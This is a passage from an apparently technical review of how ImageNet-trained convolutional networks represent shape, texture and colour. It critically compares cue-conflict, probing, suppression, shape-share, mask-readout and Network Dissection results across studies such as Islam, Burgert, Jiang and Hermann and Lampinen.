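The networks' own answers also depend on which labels are allowed. Kim and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on cue-conflict images. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With only the benchmark's categories allowed, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. The answers in the table above were restricted in a similar way, so they overstate how often the networks' top answer among all 1,000 classes would match either cue.

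To replace the benchmark, Kim and colleagues collected 6,000 images in 20 categories and made separate shape and texture stimuli from them. Human agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, and the same networks reached 46% accuracy on shape and 63% on texture when choosing among all 1,000 classes. But the shape stimuli come from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and the texture stimuli come from ten others, such as strawberries. Comparing the two accuracies therefore also means comparing different categories. The original benchmark avoided this by using the same 16 categories for both shape and texture.

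### Colour

Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, studied how five networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, represent colour from layer to layer. They measured how similar a layer's responses to different colours are, and whether those similarities stay the same from one object to another. They did not fit probes, so their results are not accuracies.

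Taylor and Xu used images of 50 objects, each in 12 colours of equal luminance and saturation, so that the networks could not tell the colours apart by brightness. For each object at a given layer, they correlated the activations for every pair of colours. The resulting 66 correlations, which they call the object's colour space, describe which colours produce similar activations for that object. They then correlated the colour spaces of all 1,225 pairs of objects and averaged the results. A high average means that colours relate to one another in much the same way whatever the object.

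In all five networks the average was high in the early layers and fell significantly from the middle layers onwards. The same thing happened when flat silhouettes, or even simple oriented bars, replaced the objects. In networks with random weights the fall was much smaller.

Taylor and Xu found the effect just as clearly in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings. Repainting removes natural pairings of colour and object, such as yellow bananas, so these pairings do not explain the effect. Training a network to recognise objects seems to mix colour with form even without them.

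Mixing did not remove the colour information. The distance between the activations for different colours of one object remained above zero in every layer of every network. It grew through most of AlexNet, shrank overall in VGG-19 and followed no clear pattern in the other three. Taylor and Xu also tested untrained copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50, and in both networks the distance was larger in every layer after training. These networks were trained to name objects, a task in which colour is often irrelevant, yet the activations in their late layers still varied with colour.

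Correlations between objects' colour spaces cannot establish at which layer a linear colour probe would work best. A probe applies the same weights to all objects, so it should do best when each colour changes the activations in the same way for every object. The early layers look more favourable in this respect, while in later layers a probe might decode the colours of familiar objects well and those of new objects poorly. But the correlations compare only the relations among the colours, so two objects can have identical colour spaces even if colour changes their activations in different directions.

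Counting the selective units in a layer does not show how well a probe can decode a feature from it. A probe can add up many units that each respond weakly to colour, so a layer with no strongly colour-selective units may still give high accuracy. Taylor and Xu cite four earlier studies of how units in convolutional networks encode colour. Only one also examined form, and it covered a small number of units in one network.

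Brightness can also be mistaken for colour. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes an experiment with words printed in hues from around the colour wheel. Hues at full saturation differ in luminance, so a network could separate some of them by brightness. The researchers repeated the experiment with varied background luminance and added luminance distractors, and the network still grouped the hues into categories with similar but not identical borders. A colour probe needs a similar control before its success in an early layer can count as evidence about hue.

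In all of these stimuli, a few pixels are enough to identify the colour. The colour of a surface is harder to work out under changing light. *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with networks trained on rendered scenes. Each scene showed one of 2,115 objects floating in a room, with one of 1,600 surface colours and one of 279 natural illuminations. The network had to name the surface colour.

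Changes in the light typically shifted the colour that reached the network by more than the distance between neighbouring surface colours. On a standard scale of perceived difference, the illuminations had a standard deviation of 8.55 units, while the median distance between neighbouring surface colours was 7.3. The object's pixels alone were therefore not enough to identify its surface colour reliably. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed cues to the illumination from the rest of the scene.

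Flachot and colleagues trained the simplest network in the study specifically to report colour. It had three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers before its output, and it became tolerant of changes in lighting gradually, over successive stages. Colour, like shape, can therefore be a shallow or a deep feature, depending on what the classifier has to report. Given that training, the result does not show what an ImageNet network computes.

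### Photographs of textures

Texture has a similar range of definitions. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) probed networks with the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 5,640 photographs in 47 categories such as "braided", so chance accuracy is about 2.1%. These photographs avoid one problem with cue-conflict pictures, because no style-transfer algorithm has combined two objects in them.

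The study tested one convolutional network, VGG-19, and three transformers, with probes fitted to an early, a middle and a deep layer of each. The probes were fitted on 80% of the images and tested on the rest. Accuracy was highest at the deepest of the three layers in VGG-19 and two of the transformers. In the third transformer, iGPT, which was trained to predict an image pixel by pixel, accuracy was highest at the middle layer. A decline after that is not surprising, because iGPT's last layers have to produce pixel predictions.

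The VGG-19 result agrees with the AlexNet one, where texture decoding kept improving up to the fully connected layers. Three probed layers are too few to locate a peak precisely, and one convolutional network is a small sample. Still, texture was most decodable late in a network for both sets of images, even though the sets have quite different defects.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that texture is shallow because it is local. The likely reason is that the categories are defined by words, so braided hair and braided rope must get the same label despite differences in colour, scale and lighting. A small patch may be enough to tell two particular weaves apart, but naming the kind of weave, like recognising an unfamiliar cat, requires ignoring a good deal of variation.

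De Paolis and colleagues also made simpler versions of every photograph, and here the later layers contributed less. The simplest were patterns of black and white squares that reproduced a single statistic of the original, describing how often certain arrangements occur in blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. To compare two layers, A and B, they used a measure called information imbalance:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σ rᵢⱼ(B), summed over the pairs i, j for which rᵢⱼ(A) = 1.

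N is the number of images, and rᵢⱼ is the rank of image j among the neighbours of image i, with 1 for the nearest. The measure finds each image's nearest neighbour at layer A and how near that neighbour is at layer B. It is close to 0 if A predicts the neighbourhoods in B and close to 1 if A gives no information about them.

Layers of VGG-19 that were far apart arranged the original photographs quite differently, so the network kept transforming them throughout. For the black-and-white patterns, the later layers were largely redundant. De Paolis and colleagues conclude that the networks process simple textures mostly in the first layers. The depth of texture processing therefore depends on the textures tested.

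The probes were less accurate on the simplified images than on the photographs because simplification had removed most of the information that distinguished the 47 categories, and no layer could restore it. The lower accuracy therefore does not show that simple textures are hard to process. Probes fitted to the photographs also failed on all the synthetic versions, including a set that preserved the original colours and much of the appearance. The direction that separates "braided" from the other categories in one set of images evidently does not separate it in another.

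### Does ImageNet training really produce a texture bias?

Cue-conflict images test which cue a network follows when two conflict, but not how much it depends on either cue in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. To measure this dependence, researchers can degrade one feature in the image and see how much accuracy drops, a procedure they call feature suppression. This procedure is unrelated to the way training can suppress a feature by making it less decodable.

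Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the usual reading of the cue-conflict results in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture category. They also suspect that the original experiment steered people towards shape, because participants answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons.

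For their own test they took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid of squares about 75 pixels wide disturbs the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid of squares about 37 pixels wide also breaks up the parts of the object. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people saw each of the same images for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of words.

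The table gives the share of the original accuracy that people and some of the networks retained.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
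| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture and almost three-quarters when the shuffled squares were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, and that cue-conflict experiments may have made this look like a reliance on texture. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, was much less sensitive to the small squares. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods was also much less sensitive, which suggests that the weakness is not inherent in the architecture. The researchers caution that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble shuffling, so these networks may have done better because they were trained on similar images.

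The conclusion about shape and texture depends on the two kinds of damage being equally severe, but the paper's own checks suggest they are not. On measures scaled so that an intact image scores 1, the bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 0.18 of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges where the squares meet. A network could therefore lose more accuracy under shuffling because it relies on shape, or because shuffling does more damage.

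Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described every image by the strength of its detail at various scales in 21 regions, using fixed formulas and no neural network. They then found the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in undamaged images. The separability J is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them, and the damage done by a manipulation is

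SDI = 1 − J(damaged) / J(clean),

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. It is 0 if the categories remain as separable as before and rises as they begin to overlap.

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. They take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, contrary to Burgert and colleagues.

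Matching the damage may not be the main reason for the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also changed both manipulations, replacing the edge-preserving filter with blur and the shuffled squares with smooth warping. When they compared one representative strength of each, without matching them by SDI, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. ResNet-50 retained 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. The exception was EfficientNet, which retained 75.5% under blur and 72.7% under warping.

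Blur also removes texture less selectively. At the representative strength, it reduced one measure of edge structure to 0.57 of its original value, so some of the lost accuracy may have depended on contours. Warping keeps an object connected and leaves most of its parts next to their usual neighbours, whereas cutting it into squares and shuffling them does not. The two studies can both be correct about their own manipulations, because a network that depends on contours and surface detail a few dozen pixels across would lose a lot of accuracy with small shuffled squares or blur, and less with smooth warping. Whether to call such detail "local shape" or "texture" is partly a matter of definition.

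Neither study changes the probe results, because both measure use and not decodability.

The suppression tests do agree that networks trained on ImageNet make comparatively little use of colour, the feature most likely to dominate if shallow features always did. Converting photographs to greyscale reduced the accuracy of Burgert and colleagues' basic ResNet-50 by less than 8%. In all ten networks that Jiang and colleagues tested, it did less harm than blur or warping at their representative strengths.

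Networks trained on other kinds of images rely more on colour and texture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical datasets and five collections of aerial and satellite images. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, where the colour of a stained tissue sample or a patch of skin can be diagnostic. Smoothing away texture hurt the networks trained on aerial and satellite images most, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas. The filter was the same in every domain, so these comparisons don't require deciding how much blur is equivalent to how much warping. The networks also had the same architecture, and so the same number of layers to compute each feature, but the domains differed in how useful colour and texture were for predicting the labels.

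## Shape masks and unit counts across the layers

The claim that convolutional networks keep most of their shape information in late layers comes largely from Islam and colleagues. They estimated what share of a layer's units respond to shape and to texture, and tried to reconstruct an object's silhouette from the layer's activations. In ResNet-50 both measures of shape rise with depth. This seems to contradict the cue-conflict probes on AlexNet, which decoded shape more accurately than texture from the first convolutional layer onwards.

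### Estimating the shares

Islam and colleagues started from PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs whose labels mark the pixels of each object. They kept the photographs with a single object and repainted each one five times, using the same five textures throughout. A shape pair is one photograph in two different textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different categories in the same texture.

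They passed many such pairs through a network and recorded each unit's activation for both images. At the last stage of ResNet-50 they count 2,048 units, which is the number of channels, so a unit here must be a whole feature map reduced to one number. For unit i, with activations a and b for the two images, they calculated the correlation

ρᵢ = Cov(a, b) / √(Var(a) · Var(b)).

A unit that responds only to texture has a correlation near 1 across texture pairs. The reason for using correlations is that they limit how little information the two activations can share:

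MI ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0.5 means at least 0.21 bits of mutual information, and 0.9 means at least 1.20 bits. The bound assumes that each activation follows a normal distribution, which is at best approximately true after a ReLU sets negative values to zero.

The bound itself does not enter the final calculation. The score s for shape adds up the units' correlations across shape pairs, and the score for texture does the same across texture pairs. A "residual" factor, standing for everything else, gets a fixed score. A softmax then turns the three scores into shares:

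share of shape = exp(s_shape) / (exp(s_shape) + exp(s_texture) + exp(s_residual)).

The method comes from *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020), which used it to decide how many dimensions to give each concept in a network that translates activations into interpretable parts. Both papers describe the score as a sum over units and set the residual score to the number of units. Taken literally, this would give the residual almost the entire share. With 2,048 units and an average texture correlation of 0.9, texture would score 1,843 and the residual 2,048, so after the softmax texture's share would be smaller than the residual's by a factor of e²⁰⁵.

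The published shares make sense only if the scores are averages. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, define them as averages, with the residual score fixed at 1. The table gives the shares that Islam and colleagues found in two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings.

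| Stage | Shape, ImageNet | Texture, ImageNet | Shape, stylised | Texture, stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

### Why the shares are not counts

These figures cannot be percentages of neurons, although Islam and colleagues read them that way, which would mean that one neuron in eight encodes shape at stage 1. If a layer's units had zero correlation across both kinds of pair, the formula would still give shape and texture 1/(1 + 1 + e), or 21%, each. That is more than the 17.0% for shape at the last stage of the ImageNet network.

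A high texture correlation lowers the shape share further, but with a shape correlation of zero it cannot go below 1/(1 + e + e), or 15.5%. The ImageNet network's shape shares at the first four stages are all lower than that, so its average shape correlations there must be negative. The design of the shape pairs explains why. Suppose a unit responds only to texture. The two images in a shape pair never have the same texture, so if the first has one that excites the unit more than average, the second comes from the other four, which are below average as a group. With five textures used equally often, the correlation is exactly −¼. A layer made up entirely of such units would have a shape share of

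e^(−0.25) / (e^(−0.25) + e + e) = 12.5%.

This is the figure in the table for stage 1. The texture share would be 43.7%, close to the published 42.2%. The shape share at stage 1 is therefore about what the method gives for a layer with no shape information.

Suppose instead that ten units in a hundred respond only to shape and ninety only to texture. The average correlation is then −0.125 across shape pairs and about 0.9 across texture pairs, which gives shape a share of 14.6%, matching stage 3 of the ImageNet network. Yet a linear probe could still decode shape perfectly by giving the ninety texture units zero weight. Shape can have a low share and still be highly decodable because the share averages over all units, while a probe can weight each unit differently.

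Esser and colleagues' own results include a similar case, from a network that classifies coloured digits and should ignore colour. The method assigned 11 of the network's 64 dimensions to colour, compared with 19 in a network trained to reproduce the images. The comparison between networks is informative, but the 11 dimensions are not evidence of eleven colour units.

The pairs also define shape loosely, because two repaintings of one photograph share the object's inner contours, its category and the layout of the background as well as its silhouette. Style transfer usually carries over a texture's colours, so colour may account for some of the large texture share at stage 1.

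The direction of change still holds. If the scores are averages, the mean correlation across shape pairs rose from −0.29 at stage 1 to −0.06 at stage 5 of the ImageNet network, while the correlation across texture pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Training on stylised images changed almost nothing in the first three stages, but at stage 5 it brought the correlation to 0.34 for shape pairs and 0.23 for texture pairs. Both networks had the same number of layers, so depth made a larger shape share possible, but the training images determined how large it became.

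In AlexNet the shape share rises and then falls. Islam and colleagues report 17.0% at conv1, 21.7% at pool3 and 18.0% at fc7. The cue-conflict probes also showed shape declining in the fully connected layers, which come last in the network.

Oliveira and colleagues applied the measure to the second-to-last layer of 624 ImageNet networks. Networks with larger shape shares had texture shares that were smaller by about the same amount (r = −0.91), which they interpret as competition between the two features. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because the shares have to add up to 100%, as they acknowledge, and because a unit driven by texture automatically has a negative correlation across shape pairs if the textures are few. Their other result is harder to explain this way. They divided the shape share by the sum of the shape and texture shares, which cancels out the residual, and this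 ratio correlated at 0.66 with shape bias measured on a different set of images. The measure therefore seems to reflect something about which feature a network favours, at least when it is used to compare networks.

### Drawing the object from a layer's activations

For their second method, Islam and colleagues froze a network and trained a small readout to label every pixel of a photograph. The labels form either an object mask, which separates the object from the background, or a category mask, which also gives the object's category, such as "horse", at each of its pixels. The simplest readout is a single 3 × 3 convolution, which amounts to a linear probe applied at every position, with nine neighbouring positions as its input.

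They scored the masks by mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that lie in both the predicted and the true region, divided by the number that lie in either. mIoU is the average over classes, expressed as a percentage, so a perfect mask scores 100. The chance level differs between object masks and category masks. If background fills three-quarters of the pixels and counts as a class, as it usually does, a readout that answers "background" everywhere scores 37.5 on object masks but 3.6 on category masks, which have 20 categories and the background. The paper subtracts one score from the other to estimate how much shape information lacks a category, but the two scores are on different scales.

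| Layer | Object, ResNet-50 | Category, ResNet-50 | Object, ResNet-101 | Category, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 4.7 |
| Stage 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 | 53.0 | 5.6 |
| Stage 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 | 57.7 | 9.4 |
| Stage 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 | 73.2 | 43.6 |
| Stage 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Last layer, untrained | 48.0 | 6.1 | 44.9 | 5.1 |

In ResNet-50, the object score improves fairly steadily until the end of stage 4, the thirteenth of the sixteen blocks, and then stops improving. The category score barely changes until stage 3, and the last two stages account for 86% of its total rise. The claim that shape emerges late therefore fits the category masks well but the object masks only roughly.

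Islam and colleagues also claim that the early layers hold a surprising amount of shape information. The stage 1 results are evidence against this, because both scores are lower than those from the last layer of an untrained network. Stages 2 and 3 give the claim some support, scoring 4.7 and 11.6 points above that baseline on object masks. A fair baseline for stage 2 would be stage 2 of an untrained network, but the paper does not report it.

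A readout that used stages 2 to 5 together gives further support. It scored 77.3 on object masks, nearly seven points more than stage 5 alone. Adding stage 1 did not change the score. The middle stages evidently hold information that the last stage lacks, but this may just be more precise edge locations, since the grid of positions gets coarser with depth. The combined readout also has more weights to fit, which may explain some of the gain.

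The scores depend a good deal on the power of the readout. With three convolutional layers instead of one, the readout scored 58.0 on object masks from an untrained ResNet-50, almost as much as the one-layer readout scored from stage 3 of the trained network. On the last stage of the trained network it scored 79.8, close to the 82.2 that Islam and colleagues reached by training the whole network to draw masks. On category masks from the untrained network, the three-layer readout did no better than the one-layer readout, scoring 6.0 against 6.1.

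Stages also differ in more than depth. ResNet-50 begins with a convolution whose kernels are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so a 3 × 3 readout at that point covers a patch of the image 11 pixels wide, or 19 after the next pooling layer. The readout must classify a pixel as object or background from a patch that may show only fur or grass. Islam and colleagues expected better masks from later stages because those stages have larger receptive fields and more channels.

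### Does a good mask depend on shape?

A readout trained on photographs can find an object by its colour or texture if these differ from the background. To rule this out, Islam and colleagues tested the readouts on photographs repainted so that one texture covers everything. The ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 45.7 on object masks and 8.5 on category masks, about as badly as an untrained network on ordinary photographs. The network trained on stylised images scored 60.3 and 26.4.

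They conclude that these networks capture the object's shape but cannot assign it the right category. That is reasonable for the network trained on stylised images, but the ImageNet network's 45.7 is too low to show that the readout recovered the silhouette at all. Its good masks on photographs probably depended on surface differences that repainting removes. However, a new readout trained on repainted images might have found outlines that this one missed.

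On ordinary photographs the order reverses. With the three-layer readout, the network trained on stylised images scored 76.4 on object masks, against 79.8 for the ImageNet network, despite having a much larger shape share. The two methods therefore rank the networks differently by how much shape information they encode. Any cue that separates object from background can raise the mask score on photographs, while the shape share counts only what stays constant when the texture changes.

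Islam and colleagues also tested whether the units with the strongest shape correlations contribute more to the masks. They set the top 300 shape units of the ImageNet network to zero without retraining the readout, and the object score fell from 70.6 to 61.6. Removing the top 300 texture units lowered it to 66.3, and removing 300 residual units lowered it to 62.9. In the network trained on stylised images, removing texture units left a lower object score (55.0) than removing shape units (58.6). The labels "shape unit" and "texture unit" are thus a poor guide to how much a unit contributes to the masks.

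The network acquired the information for object and category masks at about the same rate, although category masks depend far more on the last stages. After the first 10 of 90 passes through the training images, the object score was 77.1, compared with 79.4 at the end, and the category score was 52.9, compared with 60.0. Measured from the untrained three-layer scores, object masks had made 89% of their total improvement by then, and category masks 87%.

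### Labelling units one at a time

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) looks for individual units (channels) that match concepts people have names for. It uses images with pixel labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects. For each channel, the method finds the activation level exceeded at only 0.5% of positions, enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and marks the places above that level. It then calculates the intersection over union between the marked area and the area labelled with each concept. A channel counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if this score is above 0.04, a lenient threshold.

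Bau and colleagues found mostly colour and texture detectors in the first two layers of AlexNet and more object and part detectors in conv5. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the study, gives unit counts for an AlexNet trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. People described the image patches that most strongly activated each unit, and the counts include only units whose description other people accepted.

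| Layer | All units | Colour | Texture | Part | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| conv2 | 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
| conv3 | 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 |
| conv4 | 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 |
| conv5 | 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 |

The share of units that detect colour falls from 38% at conv1 to 5% at conv5, as expected, while the share that detect objects rises from 2% to 45%. Texture accounts for between 17% and 21% of units in each of the first four layers and drops to 9% only at conv5. The human descriptions are the better source for the early layers, because raters accepted the method's automatic labels for only 37% of the describable units at conv1, compared with 71% at conv5.

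None of these columns measures shape. The set of concepts has no shape category, as Islam and colleagues point out, and a "dog" unit could respond to fur. Patch size also affects the descriptions, because a conv1 unit covers 11 pixels, which is too small a patch for anyone to recognise a whole dog.

The counts are also a poor guide to what a linear probe could decode. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of conv5, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, but a linear probe loses nothing, because its weights can undo the rotation. When the researchers retrained the network's upper layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without.

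### Networks limited to small patches

Islam and colleagues also estimated the shares at the last stage of BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 with capped receptive fields. For comparison, they ran Network Dissection and added up the detectors for colours, materials and textures.

| Network | Shape units, estimated | Texture units, estimated | Texture detectors, Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 349 | 692 | 499 |
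| BagNet, 33 pixels | 284 | 825 | 592 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 278 | 839 | 623 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 276 | 841 | 537 |

The 276 "shape units" of the smallest BagNet are 13.5% of 2,048, barely above the 12.5% expected from a layer that responds only to texture. By this measure, its final stage is as insensitive to shape as the opening stages of ResNet-50, although the image has passed through dozens of layers. Under both methods, smaller patches are associated with more texture units, except in the 9-pixel BagNet. Islam and colleagues suggest that some textures in the Network Dissection images may not fit into such a small patch.

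Hermann and colleagues found a similar result by training networks to classify Navon letters, which are large letters made of small ones. The 17-pixel BagNet learned the small letters more accurately than the large ones, while AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small. Since the two tasks differ only in scale, this is good evidence that the BagNet struggles with shape because its patches are small. Shape may likewise look deep in an ordinary network largely because the early units cover too little of the image.

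### How shape can be both early and late

The AlexNet probes and the ResNet masks involve different tasks, and success at one does not imply success at another. A probe can identify a picture as a cat without locating the cat's edges, and a readout can trace the edges without identifying the animal, but predicting a category mask requires both.

The classifiers also use different amounts of the image. A probe on flattened activations covers the whole image even at conv1, while the mask readout covers only its 3 × 3 window. The same early layer could therefore support good image-level classification but poor masks because of this difference alone.

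The two tests also used different kinds of images. Most of the held-out cue-conflict images probably repeated an object that the shape probe had been trained on in another texture, whereas the masks in Islam and colleagues came from new photographs with ordinary backgrounds. Recognising a familiar outline in a new texture is a much easier test of shape than finding the outline of an unfamiliar horse in a field.

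Unit shares and probe accuracy can also move in opposite directions, as they do for texture. In AlexNet, the texture share falls from 35.0% at conv1 to 23.8% at pool3, while the probes of Hermann and colleagues decode texture more accurately from layer to layer. The share measures how consistently units respond to one texture picture, whereas the probes had to recognise a texture category from a picture they had not been fitted on. Later layers can respond less consistently to a given picture of fur, yet their responses can make it easier to group that picture with others of fur.

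For ResNet-50, the evidence that located categories appear late is strong. The evidence that outlines need many layers is weaker, because the readout's patch grows with the number of layers. Training the mask readout on a BagNet, whose patches stay small at every depth, would help separate the effect of patch size from that of depth. Islam and colleagues tested BagNets only with the unit counts.

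## Controlled experiments with synthetic images

In photographs, colour, texture and shape tend to go together. Limes, for example, are green, dimpled and round. Nobody knows exactly how well each of these features predicts the labels in ImageNet, so a network may favour a feature because it is easy to compute or because it predicts the label well. To separate the two explanations, Hermann and Lampinen created their own images and controlled how often each feature agreed with the label. Colour was the easiest feature for their networks, followed by shape and then texture. It is surprising that texture was harder than shape, because texture is much more local in these images.

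### The Trifeature images

Hermann and Lampinen's main image set, Trifeature, has ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 images of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 in all. To make each image, they placed a shape at a random position and angle, fully in view, then applied a texture, at a separate random angle, and a colour.

Each network had to sort images into seven classes by one target feature, such as colour. For each non-target feature, the researchers kept three of the ten values out of the training images. The basic experiments used 3,430 training images and 3,570 validation images, with no correlation between the features.

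These sizes fit the design. Seven values of each feature make 343 combinations, and ten images of each make 3,430. The two non-target features have 100 pairs of values, of which training covers 49. Validation can combine the other 51 with each of the seven target classes, which makes 357 combinations and, at ten images each, 3,570 images. If the sets were built this way, every validation image has at least one unfamiliar non-target value, and about 18% have two.

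Later studies using Trifeature have set easier tests. *SynCo* (2026), for example, trains on 800 of the 1,000 combinations and tests on the other 200, so the model has already seen most or all of the individual shapes, textures and colours in training.

The strict split helps answer an objection about overfitting. One NeurIPS reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen thought that AlexNet, with 61 million parameters, would overfit a few thousand images. Hermann and Lampinen replied that it had not, since the validation images required it to generalise to new values. They had also narrowed the fully connected layers, which hold most of AlexNet's parameters, but the network still had about 2.7 million, far more than the number of images.

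They trained each network for 90 passes through its images and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. They did this for five splits of the data, always with the same initial weights, and did not crop the images. They trained other networks on Navon letters in the same way.

### Where the probes read, and how well

All the probes used activations from the upper end of the network. In AlexNet these came from pool3, fc6 and fc7, and in ResNet-50 from just before and just after the final pooling step. An image has therefore passed through five convolutions before the first AlexNet probe and 49 before the first ResNet-50 probe. The results rank the features by difficulty at a fixed depth, but cannot show where in the early layers a feature first appears.

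Hermann and Lampinen report results only for the upper layers. They chose the end of the convolutional layers because other tasks usually reuse the activations from there, and the fully connected layers because these determine the network's answer. When a reviewer asked to see all the layers, Hermann and Lampinen offered to add earlier ones, but the published paper does not include them.

The accuracies are slightly inflated, because Hermann and Lampinen used the same validation images to choose the best of their 36 probe settings and to report the result. For Trifeature the inflation is probably no more than a few percentage points, because sampling error on 3,570 images has a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. The inflation could be larger for Navon letters, which have fewer images.

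Two other details could create small differences between trained and untrained networks without any learning. For trained networks, the researchers averaged a probe's accuracy over the five splits before choosing the best settings, which reduces the influence of chance on that choice. They also rescaled the images by the mean and standard deviation of the training data only for trained networks. These details could explain a change of a point or two in decodability, but they matter little for a large change.

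### Networks with random weights

Before the networks were trained, linear probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's pool3 and from ResNet-50. They decoded shape less accurately and texture least accurately, but both above the 14.3% expected by chance. The order was the same at all three probed layers of AlexNet, although accuracy declined across the narrow fully connected layers.

Navon letters gave high accuracy too. From pool3 of an untrained AlexNet, probes identified both the large and the small letters more than 60% of the time, where chance is 4.3%. In an untrained ResNet-50, the figure was about 25%, so the letters were harder to decode after many more random convolutions. Depth may not be the only reason, since the ResNet-50 probe also had far more activations to overfit. But the result does not support the idea that a hard feature simply needs more layers, whatever their weights.

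Random networks do this well partly because they are wide. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, cite a classical result that a linear readout can recover any smooth enough property to any desired accuracy from sufficiently many random nonlinear features. In their small simulation, two hidden numbers determine the input to a network with random weights. A linear readout recovers both numbers almost perfectly once the network has about 100 units, far fewer than the 9,216 activations in AlexNet's pool3.

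The simulation also shows that a probe can succeed without revealing much about the rest of the layer. Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the probe, predicting the activations from the two numbers, in two networks where an ordinary probe would have scored almost perfectly. The numbers accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the activations of a random network with 1,024 units, but 99% in a network trained to report them with a penalty on large weights.

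For Trifeature, this makes the gap between features more informative than the perfect score for colour. The shape and texture probes used the same activations and the same number of classes and training images, yet the texture probe was less accurate. After five random convolutions, these textures are evidently harder for a linear probe to decode than the shapes.

### Training on one feature

Training made the target feature easier to decode wherever there was room to improve. This happened for shape in networks trained on shape and for texture in networks trained on texture. In both cases, the target was easy to decode from every probed layer. Since accuracy in the untrained networks had fallen from pool3 to fc7, the gain must have been greatest at fc7. Colour had no room to improve at pool3.

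Training made the non-target features less decodable than in the untrained network, but they could still be decoded above chance. In AlexNet, they were most decodable at pool3 and became less so through fc6 and fc7, as they had before training. Earlier work had left open whether training removes irrelevant information or leaves it unused. Hermann and Lampinen found that training removes some of this information, at least in the sense that a linear probe can no longer find it.

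The way the researchers chose networks may have strengthened this suppression. They selected the version of each network with the best validation accuracy. Because every validation image had an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape, that version was likely to be one whose activations changed little with the non-target features. The researchers did not report testing whether networks chosen by another rule kept more of these features.

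The features a network was not trained on kept their order of decodability after training. A reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper pointed out that colour was more decodable than texture in networks trained on shape, and more decodable than shape in networks trained on texture. The reviewer took this as a sign that the results reflected the difficulty of the three tasks and revealed little about neural networks.

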